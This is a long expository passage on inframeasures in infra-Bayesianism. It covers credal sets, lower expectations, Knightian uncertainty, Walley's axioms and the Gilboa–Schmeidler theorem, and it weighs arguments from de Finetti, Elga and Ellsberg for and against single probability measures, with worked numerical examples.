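# Inframeasures: concave expectation functionals as a generalisation of probability measures

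## Probability measures as rules for computing expectations

An inframeasure is a generalisation of a probability measure. It assigns to each utility function, which scores the possible outcomes, a number that an agent can count on as its expected utility even when it trusts no single probability measure. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced inframeasures in 2020 as the basic object of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents whose surroundings are too complicated for them to describe in full. Inframeasures are easiest to understand by starting with ordinary probability and treating a probability measure as a rule for computing expected values, setting aside for now that it also gives probabilities to events.

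Suppose that only two outcomes are possible. A utility function is then a pair of numbers (x, y), where x and y are what the first and second outcomes are worth to the agent. A probability measure that gives the first outcome probability p assigns this pair the value px + (1 − p)y. With p = 0.3, the pair (10, 0) gets the value 3 and the pair (0, 10) gets the value 7. Any rule that assigns single numbers to utility functions in this way is an expectation functional. A rule that comes from a probability measure is linear, meaning that the value of a sum is the sum of the values and doubling a utility function doubles its value. It is also monotone, since raising x or y never lowers the result, and it gives the constant pair (1, 1) the value 1.

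The rules with these properties are exactly the probability measures. Any linear rule on pairs has the form ax + by, where a is the value of (1, 0) and b the value of (0, 1), because (x, y) = x(1, 0) + y(0, 1). A linear rule gives (0, 0) the value 0, and neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is lower than (0, 0) in any outcome, so monotonicity requires a and b to be at least 0. If (1, 1) has the value 1, then a + b = 1, and a is the probability p. Without the condition on (1, 1), the rule is still a measure, but its total mass, the amount it gives to all outcomes together, may differ from 1. Without monotonicity, a weight can be negative, and the rule is then a signed measure. For example, 1.2x − 0.2y gives (0, 1) the value −0.2, although neither entry of that pair is negative.

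The same correspondence holds on much larger spaces, provided they are compact, by a theorem usually named after Riesz. Compactness means roughly that any endless series of outcomes must keep coming arbitrarily close to at least one outcome in the space. The set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s is compact if two sequences count as close when they agree for a long time from the start. The theorem says that the continuous linear functionals are exactly the signed measures, each acting by integration, and that the probability measures are exactly the linear, monotone functionals that give the constant 1 the value 1. The expectations still determine every probability. For example, the probability that the second bit is 0 is the expected value of the utility function that equals 1 when the second bit is 0 and 0 otherwise.

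Continuity requires a distance between utility functions. The distance used here is the largest gap between the two functions' values at any outcome (or, with infinitely many outcomes, the least upper bound of the gaps). Under a probability measure, the expected values of two utility functions differ by at most this distance, because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. A small error in the utility function therefore changes the expected value only slightly. For example, the pairs (10, 0) and (8, 1) are at distance 2, and with p = 0.3 their expected values are 3 and 3.1.

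### When no hypothesis fits

An agent that computes expected values this way needs a measure, and a Bayesian agent gets one from a prior. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probability measure over everything it might observe, gives each a weight, and updates the weights as observations come in. A learning problem is realisable when the true environment is one of the hypotheses. If the prior gives the true environment any positive weight, the agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

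Without that grain of truth, the agent may be lucky or unlucky. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening post of Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, illustrates both cases with a coin. The agent believes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that the hypotheses allow. If the coin instead produces 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on, the agent has seen 21 heads after those 31 flips and gives heads a probability of 2/3, just as a run of 32 tails begins. The forecast keeps swinging back and forth, and the stretches in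 which it is badly wrong keep getting longer.

An agent's computing power limits which hypotheses it can add, because it has to compute with them and so needs at least as much power as each one requires. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives this as a reason why the realisable setting is often unrealistic. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (by Diffractor and Vanessa, the forum names of Appel and Kosoy) applies the argument to an agent acting in the world, whose environment contains the agent itself and may contain other agents that are more complex.

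A reader of the Gelb post doubted that this matters for learning. In the reader's example, a black box labels graphs by one of two rules. The label is either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group in which no two are connected. Both numbers are intractable to compute in general, but a learner that can choose its own graphs can identify the rule by submitting a graph of n nodes with every connection present. The label is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. The learner can therefore identify a hypothesis that it cannot feasibly compute. The reply beneath the post accepts the example but calls it contrived. According to the reply, someone building a learner would need a class of hypotheses that can be written down, is feasible to learn, and contains an exact description of the universe, and it is hard to believe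 that any class meets all three requirements. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem, but it seems right for agents in the open world.

### Half-known sequences

An agent that cannot describe its environment may still know something about it. The founding example of infra-Bayesianism is an infinite sequence of bits, numbered from 1, in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The agent knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits. They might come from a fair coin, they might all be 1, or they might encode the answers to the halting problem (which programs eventually stop), a sequence that no computer can produce.

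The agent's knowledge corresponds exactly to M, the set of all probability measures under which every even bit is 0 with certainty. M is convex because the even bits are still 0 under a mixture of two such measures, and it is closed because they are still 0 under a limit of such measures. A closed convex set of probability measures is called a credal set.

A Bayesian might instead pick a sensible member of M, such as the one in which a fair coin decides the odd bits, or average over the whole set. Kosoy discussed these options in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). There is no obvious way to average over a set with infinitely many dimensions, but her main objection is that any average is again a single measure, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. If those probabilities are wrong, she argued, the agent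 may fail to learn even the regular half of the sequence.

An example with two hypotheses of equal prior weight shows how this happens. Under hypothesis A, the even bits are all 0, and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Under hypothesis B, the even bits come from a fair coin, and each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.9. Suppose the actual sequence is all 0s. Each pair of bits has probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 under A and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under B, so every pair multiplies the odds in favour of B by 4.5. After ten pairs, the odds favour B by more than three million to one, and the agent forecasts the even bits as coin flips even though A predicts them perfectly. This happens because the agent weighs each hypothesis by the probability it assigns to all the bits together, so A's bad forecasts of the odd bits outweigh its good forecasts of the even ones.

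A richer prior can avoid this, so a single prior need not fail. Solomonoff's predictor, the standard idealisation of Bayesian learning, mixes all hypotheses of a very broad computable kind and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. In its ordinary form, the probabilities of the two possible next bits may add up to less than 1. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that this form can fail to learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it when the remaining bits follow no computable rule. According to the same result, a normalised version, in which the two probabilities add up to 1, learns every computable sub-pattern of this sort.

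Kusum proves a related result for a predictor ξ with access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs which may themselves call it. In the present example, let ν be the predictor that gives 0 probability 1 at every even position and copies ξ at every odd position. Since ν belongs to the class of hypotheses that ξ mixes, ξ gives any finite sequence at least 2^(−c) times the probability that ν gives it, where c depends on the length of the description ν needs. The two predictors agree at the odd positions, so their probabilities there cancel, and the sum of −log₂ ξ(0) over all even positions is at most c. The terms of this sum are nonnegative, so they must tend to 0 for the sum to stay bounded. The probability that ξ gives to 0 at even positions therefore tends to 1, whatever the odd bits are.

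So a single measure can learn the pattern, at least if it doesn't have to be computable. But it still assigns a probability to the next odd bit, and an agent that maximises expected utility will bet according to that probability.

### Knightian uncertainty and the lower expectation

Uncertainty that an agent does not express as a single probability is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. It differs from having a probability but little confidence in it. Someone who considers every bias of a coin equally likely is very unsure about the coin but still assigns probability 1/2 to the next flip. By contrast, the agent has no single probability for the odd-numbered bits of the sequence, only the set M.

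To choose between bets, an agent must still use its set of measures to assign each bet a single value. The lower expectation of a utility function is the smallest expected value that any measure in the set gives it. In the table of bets on the half-known sequence, each bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

| The bet wins if | Expected value across M | With a fair coin for the odd bits | Lower expectation |
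|---|---|---|---|
| the second bit is 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the second bit is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the first bit is 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| the first bit is 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent would pay any price below 1 for the bet that the second bit is 0, but nothing for either bet on the first bit. Holding both bets on the first bit guarantees a payoff of 1, so the pair has a lower expectation of 1, although each bet alone has a lower expectation of 0. A linear rule cannot assign these values, because it would make the pair's expectation the sum of the two separate ones, which is 0.

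This caution guarantees the agent a minimum expected utility, as long as the true measure lies in M. For example, a utility function that assigns 0.7 if the second bit is 0 and a further 0.3 if the first bit is 0 has a lower expectation of 0.7, so the agent's true expected utility is at least 0.7. This holds even if the true measure is uncomputable and the agent has not identified it beforehand. Whether an agent should maximise such a lower bound is disputed.

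A credal set can also express partial knowledge of a probability. In another conversation with Filan, Kosoy gave the example of two outcomes, where the probability p of the first is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.45. The lower expectation of the pair (x, y) is then the smaller of 0.3x + 0.7y and 0.45x + 0.55y, because an expression linear in p takes its minimum at an end of the interval. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have lower expectations of 0.3 and 0.55, which average 0.425. An equal mixture of the two pairs is the constant pair (0.5, 0.5), whose lower expectation is 0.5 because its expectation does not depend on p.

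### The 2020 sequence

Kosoy had already worked with such sets in a 2017 paper, where she called them incomplete models and described them as a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty. The paper's example is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it. She proved that, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster that comes to respect every model on the list that the true measure satisfies. The theory covers only prediction, because the forecaster observes but does not act.

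By Appel and Kosoy's account, infra-Bayesianism began as Appel's attempt to condense Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short piece. The mathematics did not work out, and Kosoy found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases. Five months later, the piece had become a sequence of long technical posts, which appeared in August 2020. Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled in the proofs and wrote the text.

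They wanted a theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards, that covers environments outside the agent's hypotheses. Such results already existed for prediction, but the two found few for reinforcement learning. Even for passive Bayesian inference, the best result they knew of assumed an ergodic environment, roughly one that settles into a fixed statistical pattern. Kosoy told Filan that the physical world will also settle into such a pattern at its heat death.

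She did not claim to have invented the theory's components. Credal sets and worst-case evaluation came from imprecise probability, a field that decision theorists and economists had been using for some time. She told Filan that a paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contained an equivalent of the sequence's rule for updating on evidence, in different mathematical language. The sequence went beyond credal sets because it needed such a rule. An agent that updates every measure in its set separately can come to prefer a different action after an observation from the one its own best plan prescribed for that observation.

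An inframeasure has two equivalent descriptions. The 2020 posts first describe it as a set of measures, whose total mass may differ from 1, each paired with a constant that the agent adds to the expected utility. The other description, which Kosoy finds more elegant, treats it as a rule for computing expectations. She told Filan that probability distributions are "just gadgets for taking expected values". In classical probability, this rule is monotone and linear. For an inframeasure, it must still be monotone but only has to be concave, which means that the value of a mixture of two utility functions must be at least as large as the same mixture of their values, as it was for the two bets on the interval.

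## The case for one probability measure and the case for a set of them

An agent that relies on lower expectations can value two bets together at more than the sum of their separate values. Defenders of a single probability measure argue that no rational agent would do this. Defenders of sets answer that the evidence is often compatible with several measures, and that an agent can act sensibly without choosing one.

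### Prices that lose money whatever happens

Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1930s that an agent's prices for bets must be probabilities, because otherwise a bookmaker can take its money without risk. Quaeghebeur (2026) presents the argument as a game in *Imprecise probability foundations*. Each possible outcome has a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. The agent names a price for every ticket, and the bookmaker then decides whether the agent must buy or sell at that price.

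Suppose the agent names 0.3 for a ticket on rain and 0.55 for a ticket on no rain, which are the lower expectations from the earlier example with p between 0.3 and 0.45. The bookmaker buys both tickets for 0.85. One of them will pay 1, so the agent loses 0.15 whether or not it rains. If the agent instead names 0.6 for each ticket, the bookmaker sells it both for 1.2, and the agent loses 0.2. With a negative price, the agent would pay the bookmaker to take a ticket that may win. Only nonnegative prices that add up to 1 guard the agent against a sure loss. With more than two outcomes, by the same reasoning, the price of a ticket on an event must equal the sum of the prices of the outcomes in it, so the prices form a probability measure.

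The argument depends on the rule that the agent must buy and sell at the same price. Quaeghebeur then relaxes this rule, so that the agent states a highest buying price for each bet, its lower expectation, and a lowest selling price, its upper expectation. With p between 0.3 and 0.45, the agent buys the rain ticket for anything below 0.3 and sells it for anything above 0.45. For the other ticket, the limits are 0.55 and 0.7. A bookmaker must therefore pay more than 1.15 to buy both tickets from the agent, and gets less than 0.85 for selling it both, so neither trade is a sure loss for the agent. Avoiding sure loss rules out some prices, such as a buying price of 0.6 for each ticket, but it doesn't force the agent to have a single measure.

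Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived a single measure from preferences, without assuming a bookmaker. His central condition is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence whenever a certain event occurs, the choice between them should not depend on what that consequence is. Suppose two plans for a walk both end in the same café if it rains. An agent that prefers the first plan should still prefer it if a museum replaces the café in both. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy this principle and six further conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility under one assignment of probabilities.

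The principle is attractive because the agent gets the same thing in the rain whichever plan it picks. Under a single measure, the shared consequence adds the same term to both expected values, so it cancels when the two are compared. Under a lower expectation it may not cancel, because changing the shared consequence can change which measure in the set is worst for each plan.

### Elga's two bets

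An agent with separate buying and selling prices may refuse both sides of a bet. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that this freedom leads to irrational behaviour. Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows that somebody will offer it A and then immediately B. It cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and will not change its opinion of H between the two offers. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one of them.

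An agent with a single probability p for H always accepts at least one of the two bets, because every p gives at least one of them a positive expected value. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4.

Suppose that the agent's probability for H is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Many writers on imprecise probability permit any action that is best under at least one measure in the set. Refusing A is best at p = 0.8, and refusing B is best at p = 0.1. The agent may therefore refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

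Elga also rejects the obvious repairs. One is for the agent to bet according to the midpoint of its interval, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent, so evidence too vague to fix a probability would still fix a price. Another repair lets each action narrow the interval, so refusing A leaves the probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and makes B attractive. But by the same rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, and someone who puts on a suede jacket would have to become confident of dry weather, although neither has learned anything about the weather.

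A last group of repairs requires the agent to accept B once it has refused A, either because it planned to or because refusing both would be an irrational sequence. Elga's counterexample is an agent called Sally, who cares only about the consequences of accepting or refusing B. Those consequences are the same whether she has refused A or was never offered it, since she holds nothing in either case. Elga concludes that a rule cannot require her to accept B in the first case and leave her free to refuse it in the second.

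This argument does not work against the lower expectation. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes this and credits the point to Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the calculation.

| Bets the agent ends up with | Payoff if H | Payoff if not H | Lower expectation for p from 0.1 to 0.8 |
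|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent has accepted A, it will accept B, because 5 is more than −5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B, because 0 is more than −7.5. An agent that foresees this knows its first decision is between $5 and nothing, so it accepts A and then B.

This rule also treats Sally as Elga demands. Having refused A, she refuses B, as she would if B were the only offer. Her attitude to B changes only if she already holds A. Under a single measure, an agent's existing bets add the same amount to the value of accepting a new bet and of refusing it, so they don't affect the choice. With the interval, accepting B lowers Sally's lower expectation by 7.5 if she holds no other bet, but raises it by 10 if she holds A. Mahtani finds this reasonable, since B is risky on its own but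 guarantees a profit when combined with A.

Others question Elga's premises. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, observes that Elga derives the double refusal only for a very permissive rule and offers no independent support for his main premise. At least one well-known rule for sets satisfies a slightly weaker premise that applies under narrower conditions, although the most permissive rules violate it too. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga assumes too much and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

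Mahtani thinks these replies fail for a different reason. She argues that they need an agent that can predict its own later choice, whereas an agent with an imprecise probability will bet in an unstable and unpredictable way. Under a permissive rule, the agent may either accept or refuse B, so it cannot work out from the rule which it will do. But a fixed expectation functional gives every option one number, so an agent that knows its functional can predict its choices except when two options tie. Elga's bets are therefore a good argument against permissive rules but a poor one against lower expectations. His remaining complaint in the errata is that an agent using lower expectations will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, which is a problem about updating.

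### When the evidence does not fix a measure

Elga opens his paper with an example that favours his opponents. A stranger pulls objects out of a bag, first a regular-sized tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems wrong to assign a probability of exactly 54%, or any other exact number, to the next object being toothpaste. According to Isaac Levi, James Joyce and Peter Walley, whom Elga quotes, an agent with the same evidence and unlimited computing power would have no better grounds for an exact number.

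The traditional response to ignorance is to spread the probability evenly, but the result depends on how the agent describes the unknown quantity. Chandler makes this point with a quantity X and its reciprocal 1/X. Suppose that a machine takes between 1 and 2 hours to make a part, and that the agent knows nothing more. An even spread over the time gives a probability of 1/2 that a part takes less than 1.5 hours. The agent could equally well describe the machine by its speed, which lies between 1/2 and 1 part per hour. A part takes less than 1.5 hours if the speed is above 2/3, and an even spread over the speed gives this a probability of 2/3. An agent that instead considers every measure on the interval possible concludes under either description that the probability may be anything from 0 to 1.

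Sometimes the data determine a set of measures directly. In an example of Quaeghebeur's, a cheap blood test cannot distinguish group A from group B. In a sample of eight people, five have A or B, one has AB and two have O. If the agent takes these frequencies as probabilities, A and B together have probability 5/8, and the probability of A alone may be anything from 0 to 5/8. Two treatments for a disease differ in how effective they are for each group.

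| | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Each treatment has an expected effectiveness of between 0.425 and 0.4875. Treatment 1 does worst if the five people all have group A, and treatment 2 does worst if they all have group B. If a doctor tosses a fair coin for each patient, the average effectiveness is 0.45 in groups A, B and O and 0.5 in group AB. The overall average is then about 0.456 however A and B are divided, which is better than the lower expectation of 0.425 for either treatment alone. A doctor with a single measure would never see an advantage in tossing the coin, because under any definite division of A and B at least one of the treatments is at least as good as the mixture.

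A single measure can still reflect how much evidence there is. Quaeghebeur compares a coin that came up heads once in two flips with one that came up heads in half of two million. The natural estimate of the probability of heads is 1/2 for both. A Bayesian who starts with every bias equally likely also gives 1/2 for both, but would revise the two estimates by different amounts after new evidence. After ten more heads in a row, Laplace's rule of succession raises the probability of heads to 12/14, or about 0.86, for the first coin and leaves it almost exactly at 1/2 for the second. Before those ten flips, however, the Bayesian would put the same price on a bet on either coin's next flip, and defenders of sets think that the price should also reflect how much evidence there is.

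### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described simple choices that many people make and that no single probability measure fits. In one example, two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the second holds them in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black. To fit both preferences, a single measure would have to give red and black from the second urn probabilities below 1/2 each, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 1.

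His other case uses only one urn. In Quaeghebeur's version, the urn holds 20 red balls and 40 balls that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Each winning bet pays $100.

| The bet wins on | Probability of winning | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| red or white | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 |
| black or white | 2/3 | $66.67 |

People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or white to a bet on red or white. Under a single probability measure, the first preference implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies the opposite, because white is included in both bets. The lower expectation agrees with both preferences.

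These choices violate the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is white. Changing this shared payoff to $100 turns them into the bets on red or white and on black or white, and the preference reverses. People who choose this way seem to care about knowing their odds. Adding white to both bets makes the odds of the bet on black known and those of the bet on red uncertain.

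Yoram Halevy investigated why people make such choices in *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007). His main round had 104 subjects and four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. The first urn held five of each colour, and the second held them in an unknown proportion. For the third, a random draw decided the number of red balls, with every number from 0 to 10 equally likely. For the fourth, a random draw decided whether all ten balls were red or all ten were black. Subjects picked a colour to bet on for each urn, with a prize of two Canadian dollars, and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet.

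Bets on the first, third and fourth urns each win with probability exactly 1/2, so anyone who computes with the stated odds should value them equally. An agent with a single measure should value the bet on the second urn at least as highly, since it can pick whichever colour it considers more likely. Halevy found that violations of these two predictions tend to occur together. Almost all the subjects who priced the three known urns equally also gave the unknown urn that price, while most of those who marked down the unknown urn also priced the known urns differently from one another.

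This weakens the evidence that Ellsberg's choices give for sets of measures. The subjects knew all the odds for the third and fourth urns, so one measure is enough to describe each, yet many subjects treated them as different from the first. Some of the dislike of unknown odds may therefore be a dislike of two-stage lotteries. These results also describe how people choose, and a common pattern of choice can be a common mistake. Ellsberg reported that some people who understood Savage's principle still stood by their choices after thinking them over. If considered judgements are evidence about rationality, this is some evidence that the choices are rational, but others who thought it over decided to follow the principle.

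### A bookmaker who knows the answers

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* turns the betting argument against single measures. Its example has two yes-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, a being that is very good at predicting both the answers and its opponent's bets, decides which question to ask. The opponent may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10, and a wrong one loses $1.

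Bob is a Bayesian who assumes his bets don't affect the true answers. He values a bet on either side at 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars, so he bets. Suppose he would bet yes on both questions. He is right about both in only one of the four cases, and in the other three Omega can ask a question that he gets wrong. If Omega predicts perfectly, Bob's average result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents per round.

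Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set instead. It contains every probability distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega picks the question. Whatever bets she considers, the set contains a distribution in which Omega asks the question she would get wrong. Her lower expectation is negative if she bets and 0 if she declines, so she declines.

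The post calls Bob's situation a Dutch book, the usual name for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. It is not one in de Finetti's sense, because Bob wins a quarter of the rounds and is certain to lose only in the long run. He loses because Omega knows more than he does. A better-informed opponent can beat a coherent gambler, so the loss does not show that Bob's probabilities are at fault.

Bob's beliefs about how Omega chooses matter more. Suppose he has a single joint distribution over the answers and Omega's question, and treats it as fixed while he decides how to bet. Then he can never decline, because whichever question Omega asks, at least one of the two answers has a probability of 1/2 or more, and a bet on that answer has an expected value of at least 5 cents. A different Bayesian could use a separate distribution for each of his betting policies. If his policy were always to bet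 on yes, he would expect Omega to find a question that he gets wrong in three cases out of four, and he would expect a loss from every other policy that involves betting. This Bayesian declines too. He doesn't have to think that his bets change the true answers, only that Omega's question depends on what Omega predicts about him, which is part of the story. The post nevertheless describes giving up the causality assumption as adopting an odd causal picture of the world.

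Ingrid needs no model of Omega, whereas a Bayesian needs one and may be unable to construct it if Omega is more complex than he is. But she does worse than she could if Omega is harmless. For example, she gives up 5 cents in every round if Omega picks its question by tossing a coin.

Declining is also not her best option if she has a coin that Omega cannot predict, because she can bet on yes if it lands heads and on no if it lands tails. She is then right half the time whichever question Omega asks, so she wins an average of 5 cents under every distribution in her set. She should decline only if Omega can predict the coin too. The thought experiment therefore works against agents that ignore how their opponent responds to them, but it does not refute single measures in general.

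### Walley's axioms

In the arguments so far, an agent computes the lower expectation from a set of measures. Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), worked in the opposite direction and started with buying prices. Let ψ(f), which Walley calls a lower prevision, be the highest price an agent would pay for a utility function f, where f may take negative values. When the agent has a price for every f in a space closed under addition and multiplication by numbers, its prices are coherent if they satisfy three axioms.

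1. ψ(f) is at least the minimum of f.
2. ψ(f + g) is at least ψ(f) + ψ(g), so ψ is superadditive.
3. ψ(λf) = λψ(f) for every number λ > 0, so ψ is positively homogeneous.

The first axiom holds because f is certain to pay at least its minimum. The second holds because an agent that will buy f at one price and g at another can get f + g by buying both. The third makes the price proportional to the stakes, which is plausible if the payoffs are in units of utility.

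Several other properties follow from these three axioms. First, ψ(c) = c for every constant c. The third axiom gives ψ(0) = 2ψ(0), so ψ(0) = 0. The first axiom gives ψ(c) ≥ c and ψ(−c) ≥ −c. By the second axiom, 0 = ψ(0) ≥ ψ(c) + ψ(−c) ≥ ψ(c) − c, so ψ(c) ≤ c and therefore ψ(c) = c.

Adding a constant c to f therefore raises its value by exactly c. Superadditivity gives ψ(f + c) ≥ ψ(f) + c and, when applied to f + c and −c, ψ(f) ≥ ψ(f + c) − c. Together, these inequalities imply ψ(f + c) = ψ(f) + c.

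The functional is also monotone. If g ≥ f at every outcome, then g − f is never negative, so ψ(g − f) ≥ 0 by the first axiom. Superadditivity then gives ψ(g) = ψ(f + (g − f)) ≥ ψ(f) + ψ(g − f) ≥ ψ(f).

The functional ψ is 1-Lipschitz, which means that if f and g differ by at most d at every outcome, then ψ(f) and ψ(g) differ by at most d. Since f ≤ g + d everywhere, monotonicity and the rule for constants give ψ(f) ≤ ψ(g + d) = ψ(g) + d. Swapping f and g gives ψ(g) ≤ ψ(f) + d. The functional is also concave, because the second and third axioms give ψ(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ tψ(f) + (1 − t)ψ(g) for t between 0 and 1.

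### The lower envelope theorem

The functionals that satisfy Walley's axioms are exactly the lower expectations of nonempty credal sets. It is easy to check that these lower expectations satisfy the axioms. Every measure in the set gives f an expected value of at least the minimum of f, so the smallest expected value is too. Multiplying f by λ multiplies all the expected values by λ. For f + g, the same measure must be used for both functions, whereas ψ(f) + ψ(g) allows a different worst measure for each, so ψ(f + g) is at least ψ(f) + ψ(g).

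For the other direction, let C be the set of all probability measures p with E_p(g) ≥ ψ(g) for every g. Every p in C satisfies E_p(f) ≥ ψ(f), so it remains to find one with E_p(f) = ψ(f). Let L be the linear functional on the multiples of f defined by L(tf) = tψ(f). For positive t, this equals ψ(tf). For negative t, it is at least ψ(tf), because ψ(tf) + ψ(−tf) ≤ ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(−tf) = −tψ(f). Since L is at least ψ on the multiples of f, the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result on extending linear functionals, extends L to all utility functions while keeping it at least ψ everywhere.

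The extended rule L is linear, and L(g) is at least the minimum of g for every g, so L(g) ≥ 0 whenever g ≥ 0. Also, L(1) = 1, because L(1) ≥ 1 and L(−1) ≥ −1. L is therefore the expectation under a probability measure, by the correspondence between linear rules and measures. That measure belongs to C, and the expectation of f under it is ψ(f).

Because credal sets are closed and convex, different sets always produce different functionals, so the prices and the set determine each other. If a set were not convex, adding a mixture of two of its members could enlarge it without changing any price, since the expected value under a mixture is never below the smaller of the two members' expected values.

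### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), derived a set of measures from an agent's preferences, as Savage had done for a single measure. Because they started with preferences, they did not have to assume that the agent has prices or even a utility scale. In their setting, an act gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each possible state of the world, so the agent can mix two acts by mixing their lotteries in each state.

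Four of their conditions are also standard in theories of a single measure. The agent can rank all acts consistently, small changes in the odds do not cause jumps in its preferences, an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the agent is not indifferent between all acts. The other two conditions are specific to the theorem:

- **Certainty independence:** if the agent prefers f to g, it still prefers f after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
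- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it considers a mixture of them at least as good as either.

Preferences satisfy all six conditions if and only if there are a utility function and a credal set such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher minimum expected utility. The preferences determine the set uniquely. Certainty independence makes the functional positively homogeneous and ensures that adding a constant to its argument adds the same constant to its value. Uncertainty aversion makes it concave. With these properties, the functional again satisfies Walley's axioms.

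The usual theory of a single measure has a stronger independence condition, under which a preference must survive mixing with any act. Ellsberg's one-urn choices violate it. Mixing a bet on red half and half with a bet on white gives a bet on red or white at half the stakes. Mixing a bet on black in the same way gives a bet on black or white at half the stakes, and the preference reverses. Certainty independence allows this reversal because the result of a bet on white depends on the state. The bet on white hedges the bet on black, since each wins in a state where the other loses.

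A theorem of this kind does not show that rationality requires its conditions. Elga notes that one could read Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory as advice for agents that are not perfectly rational, and that it would then not conflict with his view. The dispute is then about whether a perfectly rational agent may let hedges affect its preferences.

### A worked example with two outcomes

Suppose that the probability p of the first of two outcomes lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The value of a pair (x, y) is then the smaller of 0.25x + 0.75y and 0.75x + 0.25y. The worst measure always gives the better outcome the probability 0.25, so the formula simplifies to

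ψ(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/4.

This is the average of the two payoffs minus a quarter of the gap between them. It is also halfway between the expected value under a fair coin, (x + y)/2, and the smaller payoff. The agent values a bet as if it gave equal weight to a fair coin and to complete ignorance.

The pairs (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have the value 2.5. Their sum, (10, 10), has the value 10, which is 5 more than the sum of their values. Adding 3 to both entries of (10, 0) gives (13, 3), whose value is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, which is 3 more than the value of (10, 0). The pairs (10, 0) and (8, 1) are at distance 2, but their values, 2.5 and 2.75, differ by only 0.25.

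The lowest selling price of (10, 0) is −ψ(−10, 0) = 7.5, so the agent buys this bet below 2.5, sells it above 7.5 and does neither in between. If H is the first outcome, Elga's bets A and B are the pairs (−10, 15) and (15, −10). Each bet has value 2.5 − 6.25 = −3.75, but together they have value 5. The agent refuses either bet when it is the only offer and accepts both when it knows it will be offered both.

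The prices of two bets determine the credal set. Since ψ(1, 0) = 0.25, every measure in the set gives the first outcome a probability p of at least 0.25. Since ψ(0, 1) = 0.25, every measure also gives the second outcome at least 0.25, so p is at most 0.75. Every p between these limits gives each pair (x, y) an expected value of at least ψ(x, y), so no other bet narrows the interval.

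## What an inframeasure is, and what each condition does

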